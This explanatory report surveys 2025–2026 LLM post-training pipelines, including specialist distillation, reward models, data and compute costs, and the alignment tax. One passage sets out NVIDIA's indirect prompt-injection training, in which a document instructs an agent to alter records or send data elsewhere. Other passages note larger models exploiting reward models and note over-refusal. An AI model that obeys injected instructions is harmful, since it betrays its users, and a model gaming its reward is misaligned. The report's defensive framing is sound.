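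Lambert and Timbers outline four stages in DeepSeek's training of R1. DeepSeek began with a round of instruction tuning, called a cold start, to give the model a starting point for reinforcement learning. It then applied reinforcement learning to reasoning tasks. Next, it used rejection sampling to collect good answers for a second round of instruction tuning, and it finished with another stage of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek also trained smaller models on R1's output.

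In the earlier recipes, instruction tuning taught models most of what they needed to act as assistants, whereas in R1 it prepares the model for reinforcement learning and later refines the resulting behaviour.

Over its next models, DeepSeek replaced one long training run with many. DeepSeek V3.1, released in August 2025, combined reasoning and direct answering in one model. For V3.2, in December, DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to train six specialists, had them write instruction-tuning data for a general model, and then trained that model with GRPO on a mixture of tasks. Four months later, DeepSeek dropped the mixed GRPO stage for V4.

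### Why developers now train specialists

Reinforcement learning on many kinds of task at once has two problems. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes a see-saw effect, in which improving one skill makes another worse. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that as the number of task types grows, each contributes only a few examples to a training batch, which weakens the training signal for all of them. Training separate specialist models avoids both problems, and different teams can train them at the same time.

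The developer then has to get the specialists' skills into one model. Most of the leading 2026 recipes use on-policy distillation, where "distillation" means training one model (the student) to imitate another (the teacher). The student writes its own answer to a request. The teacher for that kind of request reads the answer and computes how likely it would have been to write each token. The training program then treats the difference as an advantage:

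Aₜ = log π_T(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) − log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here π_T is the teacher and π is the student. If the student gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.8, the advantage is +0.47 and the token becomes more likely. If the teacher instead gives it 0.05, the advantage is −2.30 and the token becomes less likely.

The formula is closely related to the KL penalty in RLHF. Averaged over the student's answers, the sum of these advantages equals minus the KL divergence between student and teacher. On-policy distillation is in effect RLHF with the reward removed and the teacher in place of the reference model, so the KL term is the only training signal. On-policy distillation also gives feedback on every token, whereas a program that checks a mathematical answer gives one reward for the whole text.

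### MiMo-V2-Flash and its safety specialist

Lambert and Timbers regard Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, documented in January 2026, as the first clear version of this recipe. Xiaomi started with instruction tuning on millions of examples with answers from its own specialised models. It then used reinforcement learning to train separate teacher models for search, coding, tool use, mathematics, general reasoning and safety. Finally, the student model learned from all the teachers by on-policy distillation.

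Xiaomi trained a separate specialist model for safety. A program can't check whether an answer is safe the way it can check a sum, so Xiaomi used a strong language model to score each answer against a detailed rubric and a reference answer. That score served as the reward.

On most tests the student ended up about level with its best teacher. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* reports a score of 89.3 on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition before distillation and 94.1 afterwards, against 93.9 for the mathematics teacher. Web research improved less, from 42.5 to 45.4, still below its teacher's 51.7. Creative writing fell from 90.1 to 86.2. The comparison includes no safety test, so it does not show how much of the safety specialist's behaviour the released model learned.

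A small experiment suggests that distillation can pass safety from one model to another. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) used SafeLM-1.7B, which had safety built into its pretraining, to teach SmolLM2-1.7B, a model of the same size. When the student learned from its own answers (on-policy distillation), it came close to the teacher's resistance to attacks and kept most of its usefulness. It could end up less resistant than a version given ordinary safety post-training when it learned from the teacher's answers instead. This gives developers a reason to prefer on-policy distillation for safety in particular, though the result may not hold for MiMo-V2-Flash, which has 309 billion parameters and several teachers with competing influences.

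### DeepSeek V4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra

DeepSeek V4, released in April 2026, learned from more than ten specialist models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that each was instruction-tuned on its domain, then trained using GRPO with rewards suited to that domain. DeepSeek trained separate specialists for different amounts of reasoning by varying the length penalty. It then combined the specialists through on-policy distillation, which replaced the mixed reinforcement learning stage used for V3.2.

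DeepSeek also stopped using a conventional reward model, which outputs a single number. For tasks that a program can't check, the language model itself judges answers against a rubric, and reinforcement learning trains it to judge as well as to write. DeepSeek reports that this needs only a small amount of human annotation. In its description of the specialists, DeepSeek mentions mathematics and coding but no safety specialist, and it doesn't mention safety data at any other stage of post-training.

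*Nemotron 3 Ultra* is much more explicit about safety. NVIDIA started with instruction tuning, then ran a single stage of RL with verifiable rewards that covered safety, chat, mathematics, code and tool use. It then trained specialist models and distilled them into the student model in two rounds. Some second-round teachers started from the improved student. In areas without a specialist, an earlier checkpoint of the student served as the teacher, which discouraged the student from drifting.

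One of the specialists dealt with indirect prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an AI agent reads. In a typical training task, a user makes a harmless request that requires the model to open a document, such as a CV or a support ticket. The document contains an instruction to use a different, more sensitive tool, for example to alter records or send data elsewhere. To make the attacks difficult, NVIDIA had one model rewrite each instruction until another model obeyed it, and kept only the successful versions. A program then checked whether the model in training had called the forbidden tool with the attacker's details.

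This lets developers treat a safety problem as verifiable-reward RL, so no judge has to decide what counts as harmful. It also trains a different behaviour from refusal. A model can ignore every hidden instruction in a CV and still explain to its user how to make a weapon, so learning to ignore such instructions would not necessarily lower the unsafe rate.

NVIDIA trained the chat specialist with several rounds of RLHF. The team had noticed that larger models are better at exploiting flaws in a smaller reward model, so it built a new reward model from Nemotron 3 Ultra itself. The new reward model compares two answers and scores both, using principles supplied by the developer if necessary. After each round, the team looked for weaknesses in the chat model and collected data to correct them.

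The stages contributed very different amounts to different skills:

| Test | After instruction tuning | After verifiable-reward RL | After both rounds of distillation | Specialist teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 34.5 | 44.5 | 54.0 | 50.0 |
| BrowseComp (web research) | 14.3 | 31.0 | 44.4 | 51.0 |
| OmniScience (avoiding invented answers) | 4.8 | 46.3 | 78.7 | 87.0 |
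| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools | 19.7 | 25.6 | 26.7 | 32.1 |

On the last test, distillation closed only 17% of the gap between student and teacher. NVIDIA says this is because the specialist teacher had learned from a large extra set of reasoning examples, and the student rarely wrote anything like them. A teacher that only gives feedback on the student's own answers can't pass on a method the student never tries. Distillation worked best for choices the student could already make, such as which tool to use or when to admit that it did not know. Declining a harmful request is probably also such a choice, but NVIDIA did not test this in its comparison of stages.

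### When the teacher and student are too different

Distillation can also fail when the teacher and student are too different. NVIDIA's teams trained teachers and student in parallel, often on different instruction-tuning data, and found that such teachers did not combine well. When the student was first briefly instruction-tuned on data like the teacher's before distillation, it scored 46.7 on GDPval, a test of office work, compared with 35.3 without this step.

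*MOPD* (2026), the MiMo team's paper on the method, reports that distillation ran smoothly when the teachers came from the same original model as the student but became unstable with outside teachers. One of those unstable runs collapsed at around step 18.

This may help explain why developers disagree about how much of the teacher's output to use. The formula above uses only the token the student wrote. DeepSeek found that too noisy and instead compared the two models' probabilities for every token in the vocabulary. NVIDIA tried matching the full vocabulary, or only the most likely tokens, and got worse results on some agent tasks. In the MiMo team's experiments, matching the most likely tokens worked about as well as the simple formula with related teachers, but it collapsed with outside teachers. Fuller matching may be safe only when the teacher is familiar with the kind of text the student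 writes, as NVIDIA's researchers suspect, but none of the three teams tested DeepSeek's and NVIDIA's models side by side.

NVIDIA's next recipe, in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), limits the damage a mismatched teacher can do. In the second of two distillation stages, it replaces the teacher's probability with a mixture of 20% teacher and 80% student. If the student gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.0005, the mixture changes the advantage from −6.9 to −0.22, which is about as low as it can go.

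NVIDIA's October 2026 recipe puts safety data into instruction tuning, adding material on demographic bias and on chemical, biological and similar knowledge that has both harmless and dangerous uses. The next stage trains on checkable tasks and human-style preferences together, sending each answer to whichever program or reward model can score it. NVIDIA then trains an "alignment teacher", mainly with RLHF, using a reward model that compares the teacher's answers with a fixed answer from Google's open model Gemma 4. This teacher handled 20% of the prompts in the first distillation stage and 30% in the second, but its purpose is good conversation, and none of the teachers specialises in safety. The smaller Lightning model is trained without specialist teachers, using only instruction tuning and reinforcement learning.

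### MAI-Thinking-1 and GLM-5

Microsoft took a more conservative approach with MAI-Thinking-1, released in June 2026. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* describes just three specialists: one for science, mathematics and competitive coding, one for agent tasks, and one for helpfulness and safety. Microsoft combined them by instruction tuning on their answers, which makes this stage off-policy. A light round of reinforcement learning then improved safety and style and reduced over-refusal.

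The third specialist's training shows how a developer can prevent a harmful answer from earning a high reward because it is well written. Microsoft trained a reward model on human preference scores from 1 to 5. In an audit, this model gave at least a 3 to 87.8% of the answers that broke Microsoft's safety policy. Microsoft therefore added a gate that gives the lowest possible reward to any answer a safety judge finds in breach of the policy, regardless of its other scores. Adding a safety score to the total would not reliably have fixed the problem, because a well-written answer could still offset a low safety score.

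The judge also checks whether the model should have refused fully, refused partly and offered a safer alternative, or given a proper answer despite a sensitive subject. Microsoft gathered the harmful prompts from human testers and automated attacks. It added borderline prompts that the model should answer, some of which it found by searching its ordinary training data for sensitive topics. The reward penalises unnecessary refusals as well as help with dangerous requests.

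In the combined instruction-tuning data, helpfulness and safety made up 33% of the examples but only 2% of the tokens, because mathematical reasoning takes far more text. Microsoft AI reports that this did not harm either ability. However, the final reinforcement learning stage needed some mathematics and coding tasks, because the model's reasoning slowly deteriorated without them.

GLM-5, a Chinese model from February 2026, went through instruction tuning followed by reinforcement learning on reasoning, then agent tasks, then general tasks. Distillation between stages presumably helps preserve what the model learned earlier. Kimi K2.5, from January, used a simpler sequence of instruction tuning on text, then reinforcement learning on text and images together.

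It isn't clear how much these developers lose by not using on-policy distillation. Timbers said on Interconnects that it is still uncertain how much better the method is than instruction tuning on specialists' answers. Lambert added that the recipes may differ less than the reports suggest, because each developer chooses what to describe and how. A company that trained specialists but mentioned only the main sequence of stages would seem to have a much simpler recipe than it did.

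### Why DPO left the leading recipes

Llama 3, Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 all used DPO, but the main stages of the 2026 recipes do not include it. These recipes still use judgements of quality, now as rewards during reinforcement learning. NVIDIA and Microsoft get these rewards from a reward model, while Xiaomi and DeepSeek use a rubric-based judge. Once a developer has a large reinforcement learning system running, adding another source of reward is fairly easy, whereas DPO needs a separate stage.

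Lambert also thinks DPO's usefulness depends on where the training answers come from. When a developer trains a model on answers from other companies' models, as the Allen Institute did with Olmo 3, those answers differ a good deal from what the base model would write. This leaves what Lambert calls rough edges, which DPO smooths. A developer that produces the answers with its own models has fewer rough edges, so DPO helps less. Lambert still recommends DPO to teams that are building a recipe from scratch and want cheap improvements.

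NVIDIA's recent models only partly fit this account. Nemotron 3 Ultra's instruction-tuning data includes many answers from DeepSeek, GLM, MiniMax and other outside models, but its training has no DPO stage. Perhaps the long period of reinforcement learning and distillation on the model's own answers does the same smoothing as DPO. If so, on-policy training after instruction tuning matters more than where the tuning answers came from.

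Timbers is less convinced that developers had a good reason to drop preference training as a separate stage, and suggested on Interconnects that some of these changes follow fashion more than careful experiments. Timbers cited Nemotron 3 Super, the predecessor of the 3.5 version, which NVIDIA trained with three rounds of verifiable-reward RL, then RL on software engineering, and finally a traditional RLHF stage. Timbers said the RLHF stage brought "pretty massive gains" but gave no figures, so it is unclear which abilities improved or by how much.

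NVIDIA seems to have agreed about RLHF, since it later kept the method for the chat specialist in Nemotron 3 Ultra and gave it a larger role in Nemotron 3.5 Super. Super scored 52.7 on the company's internal chat test, against 34.3 for the older and much larger Ultra. On IFBench, which tests how well models follow precise instructions, Super scored 70.9 and Ultra 82.9. The two models differ in too many ways for either result to measure the effect of RLHF.

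A successful RLHF stage does not show that DPO would have done as well, either. Ivison and colleagues measured only a small gap between PPO and DPO, so a large loss of quality is unlikely to be why developers abandoned DPO for ordinary chat. However, their models did not go through the long reasoning and agent training of 2026. For models that did, the better explanation is probably the convenience of putting every kind of feedback into one system.

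### What the published recipes leave out

Lambert and Timbers's survey includes no training recipes from Anthropic or Google, and none from OpenAI after InstructGPT. They note that closed developers used many stages of RLHF in 2024, but don't give the order of the stages, the data used or where safety training fits. Lambert said that one of the hardest things to learn from these companies is how they divide their computing between pretraining and post-training, because the division reveals where they expect progress.

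In its brief model card for V4, DeepSeek (2026) describes post-training as an "optimization training phase" that uses question-and-answer pairs. The company's researchers produce the pairs by hand or automatically, and a small portion may draw on anonymised user messages. The card does not describe any safety training, and it omits reinforcement learning, specialists and distillation, all of which appear in DeepSeek's technical report on the same model.

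The evidence that DPO has declined therefore covers only developers who publish their methods. When Timbers suggested that the largest companies may not need the kind of preference data used for Olmo 3, Lambert replied that they may just not be telling anyone.

### The recipes side by side

The table's rows on Llama, Tülu, Olmo, DeepSeek-R1 and GLM-5 are based on the survey by Lambert and Timbers, and "Not specified" means that the survey does not include the information.

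| Model | Date | Stages in order | Preference method | Place of safety data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | March 2022 | Instruction tuning; reward model; PPO | RLHF | No separate stage |
| Llama 2 | July 2023 | Instruction tuning; repeated rounds of rejection sampling and PPO | RLHF with two reward models | Separate safety reward model |
| Llama 3 | July 2024 | Six rounds of reward model, rejection sampling, instruction tuning and DPO | DPO, with a reward model as filter | Not specified |
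| Tülu 3 | November 2024 | Instruction tuning; DPO; verifiable-reward RL | DPO | Not specified |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | Instruction tuning; reasoning RL; instruction tuning on selected answers; final RL | Not specified | Not specified |
| Olmo 3 | Late 2025 | Instruction tuning; DPO; verifiable-reward RL | DPO on pairs from larger and smaller models | Not specified |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | January 2026 | Instruction tuning; specialists; on-policy distillation | Rubric-based judge during RL | Safety specialist |
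| GLM-5 | February 2026 | Instruction tuning; reasoning RL; agent RL; general RL | Not specified | Not specified |
| DeepSeek V4 | April 2026 | Specialists (instruction tuning, then GRPO); on-policy distillation | The model judges answers against rubrics | No safety specialist named |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | June 2026 | Instruction tuning; verifiable-reward RL; two rounds of specialists and distillation | RLHF for the chat specialist | General RL stage; specialist for prompt injection |
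| MAI-Thinking-1 | June 2026 | Three specialists; instruction tuning on their answers; light RL | RLHF with a human-preference reward model, plus AI judges | Helpfulness and safety specialist; both combining stages |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super | October 2026 | Instruction tuning; joint verifiable-reward RL and RLHF; specialists; two-stage distillation | RLHF in the joint stage and for the alignment teacher | Instruction tuning |

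## What do the pipelines cost in data, computing and staff?

Few developers publish what their post-training costs. OpenAI gave computing figures for InstructGPT in 2022, but most later numbers are estimates by researchers who have run similar projects or by analysts who work from company accounts. The money goes to people who write and judge answers, to chips, and to the staff who run the training. Computing was a small part of the cost in 2022 but is now probably the largest part for the leading companies.

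### How a preference contract runs

Developers usually buy human comparisons from companies such as Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor, which recruit and manage the annotators. Lambert describes, for example, a fairly small contract worth about $500,000 over six weeks. Before the contract starts, the developer and the vendor agree on detailed instructions that cover priorities and corner cases. The developer then gives the annotators access to its model. Typically, an annotator chats with the model, receives two answers and rates them on a scale from a strong preference for one to a strong preference for the other. A scale with an even number of points rules out ties. Developers usually reduce the rating to a win or loss when they train the reward model.

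The vendor delivers the data in weekly batches. The first weeks are mostly for calibration, and the developer can expect to throw out a larger share of these batches because of quality problems. By the fourth or fifth week, the new pairs should be visibly improving the model. A team without a working RLHF system may see no improvement by then, but it still has to keep collecting data, even if it has little confidence in the model whose answers the annotators are judging.

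Lambert's *The state of post-training in 2025* (Interconnects, January 2025) put the price of a human comparison at about $5 to $20. At those prices, a $500,000 contract buys between 25,000 and 100,000 comparisons. If a developer pays $10 per comparison and discards a quarter of them, each one it keeps effectively costs $13.33.

Buying the data can also be slow and difficult. Vendors have a limited supply of good annotators and favour customers with large budgets or famous names. Developers have to book specialists in mathematics or coding weeks ahead. Lambert describes vendors repeatedly failing to deliver what they had agreed until customers threatened legal or financial action. Default contract terms often forbid buyers from publishing the data, and as of 2026 Lambert knows of no open model whose developer has released all its human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Outsiders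 therefore can't check the prices or the quality. Lambert thinks developers have probably spent millions of dollars on comparisons that were never used in a final model.

### Why old comparisons go stale

Suppose an early version of a model pads its answers, and annotators keep choosing the shorter of each pair. After training on those choices, the model stops padding, and its worst remaining fault is inventing references. The old pairs contain few invented references, so the reward model has had few examples from which to learn to penalise them. The developer therefore needs annotators to compare answers from the new model.

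Using on-policy data means collecting new comparisons as the model changes. Meta collected 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2 in 14 stages, an average of 100,000 per stage. At the lowest price, each stage would require about one $500,000 contract.

Example answers for instruction tuning don't have this problem, so there is less time pressure and the examples can be reused. Lambert says the other main uses of human data today are writing prompts and creating tasks at the limit of what models can do.

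### What 1.4 million comparisons would cost

| Who compares the answers | Price per comparison | Price of 1.4 million |
|---|---|---|
| People | $5 to $20 | $7 million to $28 million |
| An AI judge | Less than $0.01 | Less than $14,000 |

In the same Interconnects piece, Lambert guessed that all of Llama 2's post-training, including safety work and other items, cost about $10 million to $20 million. At the top price, the human comparisons alone would cost more than that. Meta may have paid nearer $5 per comparison, which would make sense for such a large order, or Lambert's total may be too low. The prices are also from 2025, so they may differ from what Meta paid for a 2023 model.

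Lambert estimates that post-training Llama 3.1 cost more than $50 million, possibly much more. The amount of preference data was similar to Llama 2's, so the increase over Llama 2 must have come mainly from elsewhere, and Lambert points to larger models and a post-training team of about 200 people. The original LLaMA of early 2023, which had only instruction tuning, cost far less than $1 million to post-train.

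A comparison by an AI judge costs less than a cent, at least 500 times less than the cheapest human comparison. In Lambert's experience, AI judges only became practical with models as good as GPT-4. The leading companies were still buying human data for some of their training and evaluation in 2025. The price of an AI comparison doesn't include checking the judge, and a poor judge can do more harm than good, as Zhang and colleagues found with iterative DPO. Human judges also have known biases, and Lambert lists several, including a preference for long answers, flattery and a good opening.

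The rest of the pipeline can be expensive even when judgements are cheap. Lambert estimates that Tülu 3 cost over $1 million, although the Allen Institute for AI bought no human data for the project.

Some preference pairs need no judge. In mathematics, a program can pair a correct answer with an incorrect one. For instructions about form, a developer can ask a model for a short poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with "g", then ask again without the letter rule. The developer then pairs both poems with the full request, using the poem that follows the rule as the chosen answer and the other as the rejected one.

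### Getting more out of each comparison

A developer can also save money by asking annotators to compare only pairs of answers whose outcome is uncertain. If p is the probability that one answer wins under the Bradley-Terry model, p(1 − p) is a rough measure of how informative the comparison will be. An evenly matched pair scores 0.25 and a pair in which one answer has a 90% chance of winning scores 0.09, so annotators' time is better spent on the evenly matched pair.

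*Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos, 2025) tested this idea in a simulation of 100 items with hidden scores. Its adaptive method chooses each round's pairings based on earlier results, as some chess tournaments do, and needed fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average. Random pairing with a Bradley-Terry model needed more than 17,500 comparisons to recover the hidden scores more accurately than the adaptive method did, so the adaptive method saved about 86% of the comparisons.

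It isn't clear how much of that saving a developer would keep in a real contract, because the annotators would have to wait while the developer analysed each round and chose the next pairs. The simulation also ranks a fixed set of items, whereas a reward model has to score answers that nobody has compared.

### The people who do the comparing

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write and rank answers for InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues screened them partly on how well they spotted sensitive content, and reported that the contractors agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons. Some of the money spent on preference data therefore pays for comparisons on which contractors disagree, and careful training cannot turn that disagreement into a clear signal.

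Labelling harmful text has been badly paid work. In January 2023, Billy Perrigo reported in *Time* that workers in Kenya took home about $1.32 to $2 an hour for labelling descriptions of sexual abuse, violence and self-harm. Their employer, Sama, had contracts with OpenAI worth about $200,000 in total. OpenAI wanted the labels for a tool that detects toxic text, not for preference pairs. Four workers told Perrigo that the job had mentally scarred them.

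Developers now also want judgements that only an expert can make. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), citing Bloomberg, lists advertised rates of $400 an hour for attorneys, $170 for experts in condensed matter physics and up to $120 for software engineers. Experts make up 30% of the participants on Prolific, a British platform for data work. If an attorney needs half an hour to compare two legal memos, the comparison costs $200, ten times the top of Lambert's range.

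It is hard to tell from an advertised hourly rate what a contractor earns in a year, because the work comes in projects. The annotators' circumstances could also affect the models. Lambert notes that professional workforces now produce the data for the most popular models, and that it remains an open question who these people are and how their workplaces shape their choices. For example, an annotator who both writes a request and judges the answers might reward a model for agreeing with them, but splitting these tasks between two people makes a live conversation impractical.

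### What InstructGPT cost in computing

Ouyang and colleagues measured computing in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work a machine does in a day at 10¹⁵ operations a second. The last column of the table converts their figures into rough costs on a more recent chip.

| Training run | Petaflop/s-days | Share of pretraining | Rough cost at recent prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 pretraining | 3,640 | 100% | $800,000 |
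| Instruction tuning | 4.9 | 0.13% | $1,100 |
| PPO | 60 | 1.6% | $26,000 |

In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, the research group Epoch AI assumes that renting a chip costs $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. It also assumes that chips run at 15% to 35% of full speed in pretraining and instruction tuning, and at 5% to 20% in reinforcement learning. The conversion uses the midpoint of each range, so the same number of operations costs about twice as much in reinforcement learning.

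PPO took about 12 times as much computing as instruction tuning, but both took far less than pretraining. At these prices, either would also cost far less than a single $500,000 preference contract. The figures cover only the final runs for the largest model. As the title of Epoch AI's analysis indicates, most research and development computing goes to other work, such as experiments and runs that never become products.

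### How much memory each method needs

The methods also differ in how many models they must hold in memory at once. In a common set-up, each parameter being trained takes 16 bytes: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient (used to update the weight), 4 for a more precise copy of the weight and 8 for two running averages. A frozen parameter takes only 2 bytes. For a model with 70 billion parameters, that comes to 1.12 terabytes (TB) in training and 0.14 TB frozen.

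| Method | In training | Frozen | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Language model, value model | Reward model, reference model | 2.52 TB |
| GRPO | Language model | Reward model, reference model | 1.40 TB |
| DPO | Language model | Reference model | 1.26 TB |
| Instruction tuning | Language model | None | 1.12 TB |
| LoRA | Small set of added weights | Language model | Little over 0.14 TB |

These totals assume that all the models are the same size, and they exclude the working memory for the text. With 80-gigabyte chips, PPO would need at least 32, DPO 16 and LoRA two.

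Developers can reduce PPO's memory use by choosing smaller reward and value models, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT with models of only six billion parameters. With models of that size, PPO on a 70-billion-parameter model needs about 1.37 TB, barely more than DPO. The drawback is that larger language models can become good at exploiting a smaller reward model, as NVIDIA found with Nemotron 3 Ultra. Developers can also reduce DPO's memory use. Because its preference pairs are fixed, they can compute the reference model's probabilities once, store them and unload the model, which lowers the total to 1.12 TB, the same as instruction tuning.

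### Why generating answers takes so long

RLHF takes time as well as memory, because the model has to generate new answers at every step. Wei, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) note in *RLHFless* that generating these answers dominates running time and resource use.

A language model writes one token at a time, so an answer of 1,000 tokens takes 1,000 passes through the network, one after another. Later training on that answer can process all the tokens together because they already exist.

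Answers also vary in length, which can leave chips idle. Suppose eight chips each generate one answer, and seven of the answers take one minute while the eighth takes ten. If the training step waits for all of them, the chips spend only 17 of their combined 80 minutes generating and are idle for the other 63. The chips that update the weights are also idle until the answers are ready, and the next batch of answers can't start until the update is finished.

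Wei and colleagues found another source of waste when they used GRPO to train a three-billion-parameter model on school mathematics. The model wrote four answers to each request on separate chips, and each chip processed the request from scratch. This repeated work took about 22% of the total chip time.

One remedy is to let the model keep generating answers while its weights change. Some answers then come from an older version of the model, and Wei and colleagues cite several studies in which this made training less stable or the final model worse. Their own system runs the steps in order. It processes each shared request once, groups requests that should have answers of similar length, and rents chips only while it needs them. Compared with a leading existing system, it cut costs by up to 44.8% and ran up to 1.35 times as fast. They tested it on 16 chips and in a simulation of a larger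 cluster, so the savings at a leading company could be quite different.

Agent tasks have made the wait for a model to finish its attempts much longer. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) reproduces Microsoft AI's timings for a million attempts in one day of a production run. The median attempt took two minutes for instruction-following tasks, seven for mathematics and science, and 93 for software engineering, where the model typically took 249 turns. Long attempts also need more memory, and grading by another language model uses more computing.

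### Staff and coordination

Salaries may account for much of the difference between Lambert's figures for Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. If each of the 200 people on the Llama 3.1 team cost Meta an assumed $250,000 a year, a year of their work would cost $50 million, which equals Lambert's lower bound for all of post-training.

Much of the work is coordination. When a contract for preference data begins, the training code, the tests and the plan for using the data have to be ready, because the team needs to tell the vendor within days what to change. Lambert warns that data which doesn't fit directly into an existing pipeline is often out of date before anyone uses it. Lambert also thinks few organisations have the people and expertise to make full use of human preference data. Recipes with many specialist models add to this work.

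More money does not always speed up post-training. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* argues that OpenAI didn't apply its new post-training methods to the much larger GPT-4.5 because scaling them up takes a lot of experimenting, which is slower and more expensive on a large model, and because good data takes time to design and collect. OpenAI was short of time because competitors were threatening its revenue.

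In November 2026, Lambert said at Cornell that matching the leading companies' complete post-training was quickly moving out of reach for other organisations, much as pretraining had by early 2023. Lambert thinks the problem can be solved with enough funding and commitment.

### The data market in 2026

Mercor's revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, up 70% from a year earlier, according to a Chinese summary of a report by The Information (茄子, 2026, *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*). About 91% of it came from companies that build foundation models. Mercor pays roughly two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, which would be about $410 million for those six months. Investors valued the company at $20 billion in November. Its chief executive says its network has more than five million experts (Foody, 2026, *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*).

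What data companies sell has changed along with the training recipes. Kantrowitz (2026), in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*, reported in February that Scale AI now works mostly on reinforcement learning. Mercor bought Deeptune, which had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications for AI agents to practise in. Each copy, called a training environment, gives the model a task, lets it use the software and checks the result.

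Environments can be expensive. A single high-quality software engineering task can cost more than $10,000, according to 许's *SemiAnalysis最新对谈*, a Chinese account of a discussion among analysts at the research firm SemiAnalysis. The analysts expected the leading developers to spend more than $10 billion on data in 2026.

A $10,000 task with an automatic check may still be better value than 1,000 comparisons at $10 each. The comparisons describe one model's answers and become outdated when the model changes, but the task can score any later model's attempts. If developers use it for 100,000 attempts, it costs ten cents per attempt, excluding computing. A model that always succeeds at the task can learn nothing more from it, so the developer eventually has to buy a harder one.

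### Does data or computing cost more?

In *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, Zhu and Kang compared the main data-labelling companies' total estimated revenue for 2024 with the computing cost of training six leading models released that year. The revenue was about 3.1 times the computing cost. The comparison favours their conclusion because it counts the companies' sales to all customers but only the final training runs of the six models.

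Zhu and Kang also looked at individual models. MiniMax-M1, a Chinese reasoning model, used about $500,000 of computing and about 140,000 training examples for its reinforcement learning. At an assumed $100 per example, the data would have cost $14 million, or 28 times as much as the computing. Zhu and Kang point out that the data would still have cost more than the computing at $10 per example. But $100 is what a human-made example might cost, and developers can get many examples from other models for far less.

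For the largest companies, the balance had almost certainly shifted towards computing by 2026. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, according to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You). That is close to what SemiAnalysis analysts expected all the leading developers to spend on data in the whole year. Anthropic's computing bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, and Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that less than a third of it went on serving customers.

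The most recent estimate of post-training's share also comes from SemiAnalysis, and Lambert used it in the Cornell talk. It covers the computing of Anthropic and OpenAI together:

| Use of computing | First quarter of 2024 | Fourth quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 67% | 7% |
| Post-training and reinforcement learning | 5% | 55% |

The later quarters are projections, and neither company has published such a breakdown. If the 55% applied to Anthropic's third-quarter spending, post-training would have cost it more than $5 billion. For InstructGPT, instruction tuning and PPO together used less than 2% as much computing as pretraining, whereas SemiAnalysis estimates that post-training uses almost eight times as much. The InstructGPT figure covers only final runs, so comparing the two figures overstates the change, but it is still very large.

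### How much of the bill pays for safety?

None of these developers publishes a separate budget for safety training, but their disclosures suggest that most of the growth in spending has gone on general ability. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and that for 18 months all the improvement in its models came from post-training and more reinforcement learning. Anthropic has similarly said that its Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet models had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on its own index of abilities, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. Developers are paying for software engineering tasks and lawyers' opinions because they want models that can do that work.

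Data specifically for safety seems to account for little of the computing. The computing needed for instruction tuning rises roughly in proportion to the number of tokens. When Microsoft combined its specialist models into MAI-Thinking-1, helpfulness and safety data together made up 2% of the tokens, so safety data used at most about 2% of the computing for that stage. Microsoft has not said how much computing its other safety training used.

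Human safety data need not be a large expense either. At Lambert's prices of $5 to $20 each, 100,000 safety comparisons would cost $500,000 to $2 million, or 1% to 4% of the $50 million that Lambert gives as the minimum for Llama 3.1. Finding the harmful requests, writing the policy and testing the result would add to this, and expert judgements on subjects such as biological weapons would cost far more than $20 each.

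Some safety spending goes to monitoring models rather than training them. Lambert cites an OpenAI figure from August 2026 that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as running the monitored models. For a company operating at OpenAI's scale, this could easily exceed what it spends on teaching models to refuse.

Most of the cost can't be divided neatly between safety and instruction following, because the same reward models, reinforcement learning system and staff serve both. A model that gets better at following instructions may also get better at following a safety policy. Adding safety data to an existing pipeline is fairly cheap, but if the safety gains depend on the rest of the pipeline, a developer without one would have to pay for that too.

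## What does safety training cost in usefulness?

Training that makes a model safer or more helpful can also make it worse at other things. Researchers call this loss an alignment tax, and measure it by giving the model the same ability test before and after training:

alignment tax = score before − score after

If a reading comprehension score falls from 70 to 66 after safety training, the alignment tax is four points. If the score rises, there is no tax on that ability. Ability tests miss some losses, though. A model may refuse a harmless question that it could answer correctly, or give nearly the same answer every time it is asked.

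### The alignment tax in InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues found that PPO lowered GPT-3's scores on tests of reading comprehension (SQuAD and DROP), choosing a sensible ending to a passage (HellaSwag) and translating French into English. They worried that large losses would give people a reason to use more capable models without this training. InstructGPT had no separate safety stage, so these losses came from preference training in general.

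Their remedy, PPO-ptx, mixes ordinary pretraining text into the reinforcement learning. The model then maximises

average r(x, y) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) + γ × average log π(pretraining text)

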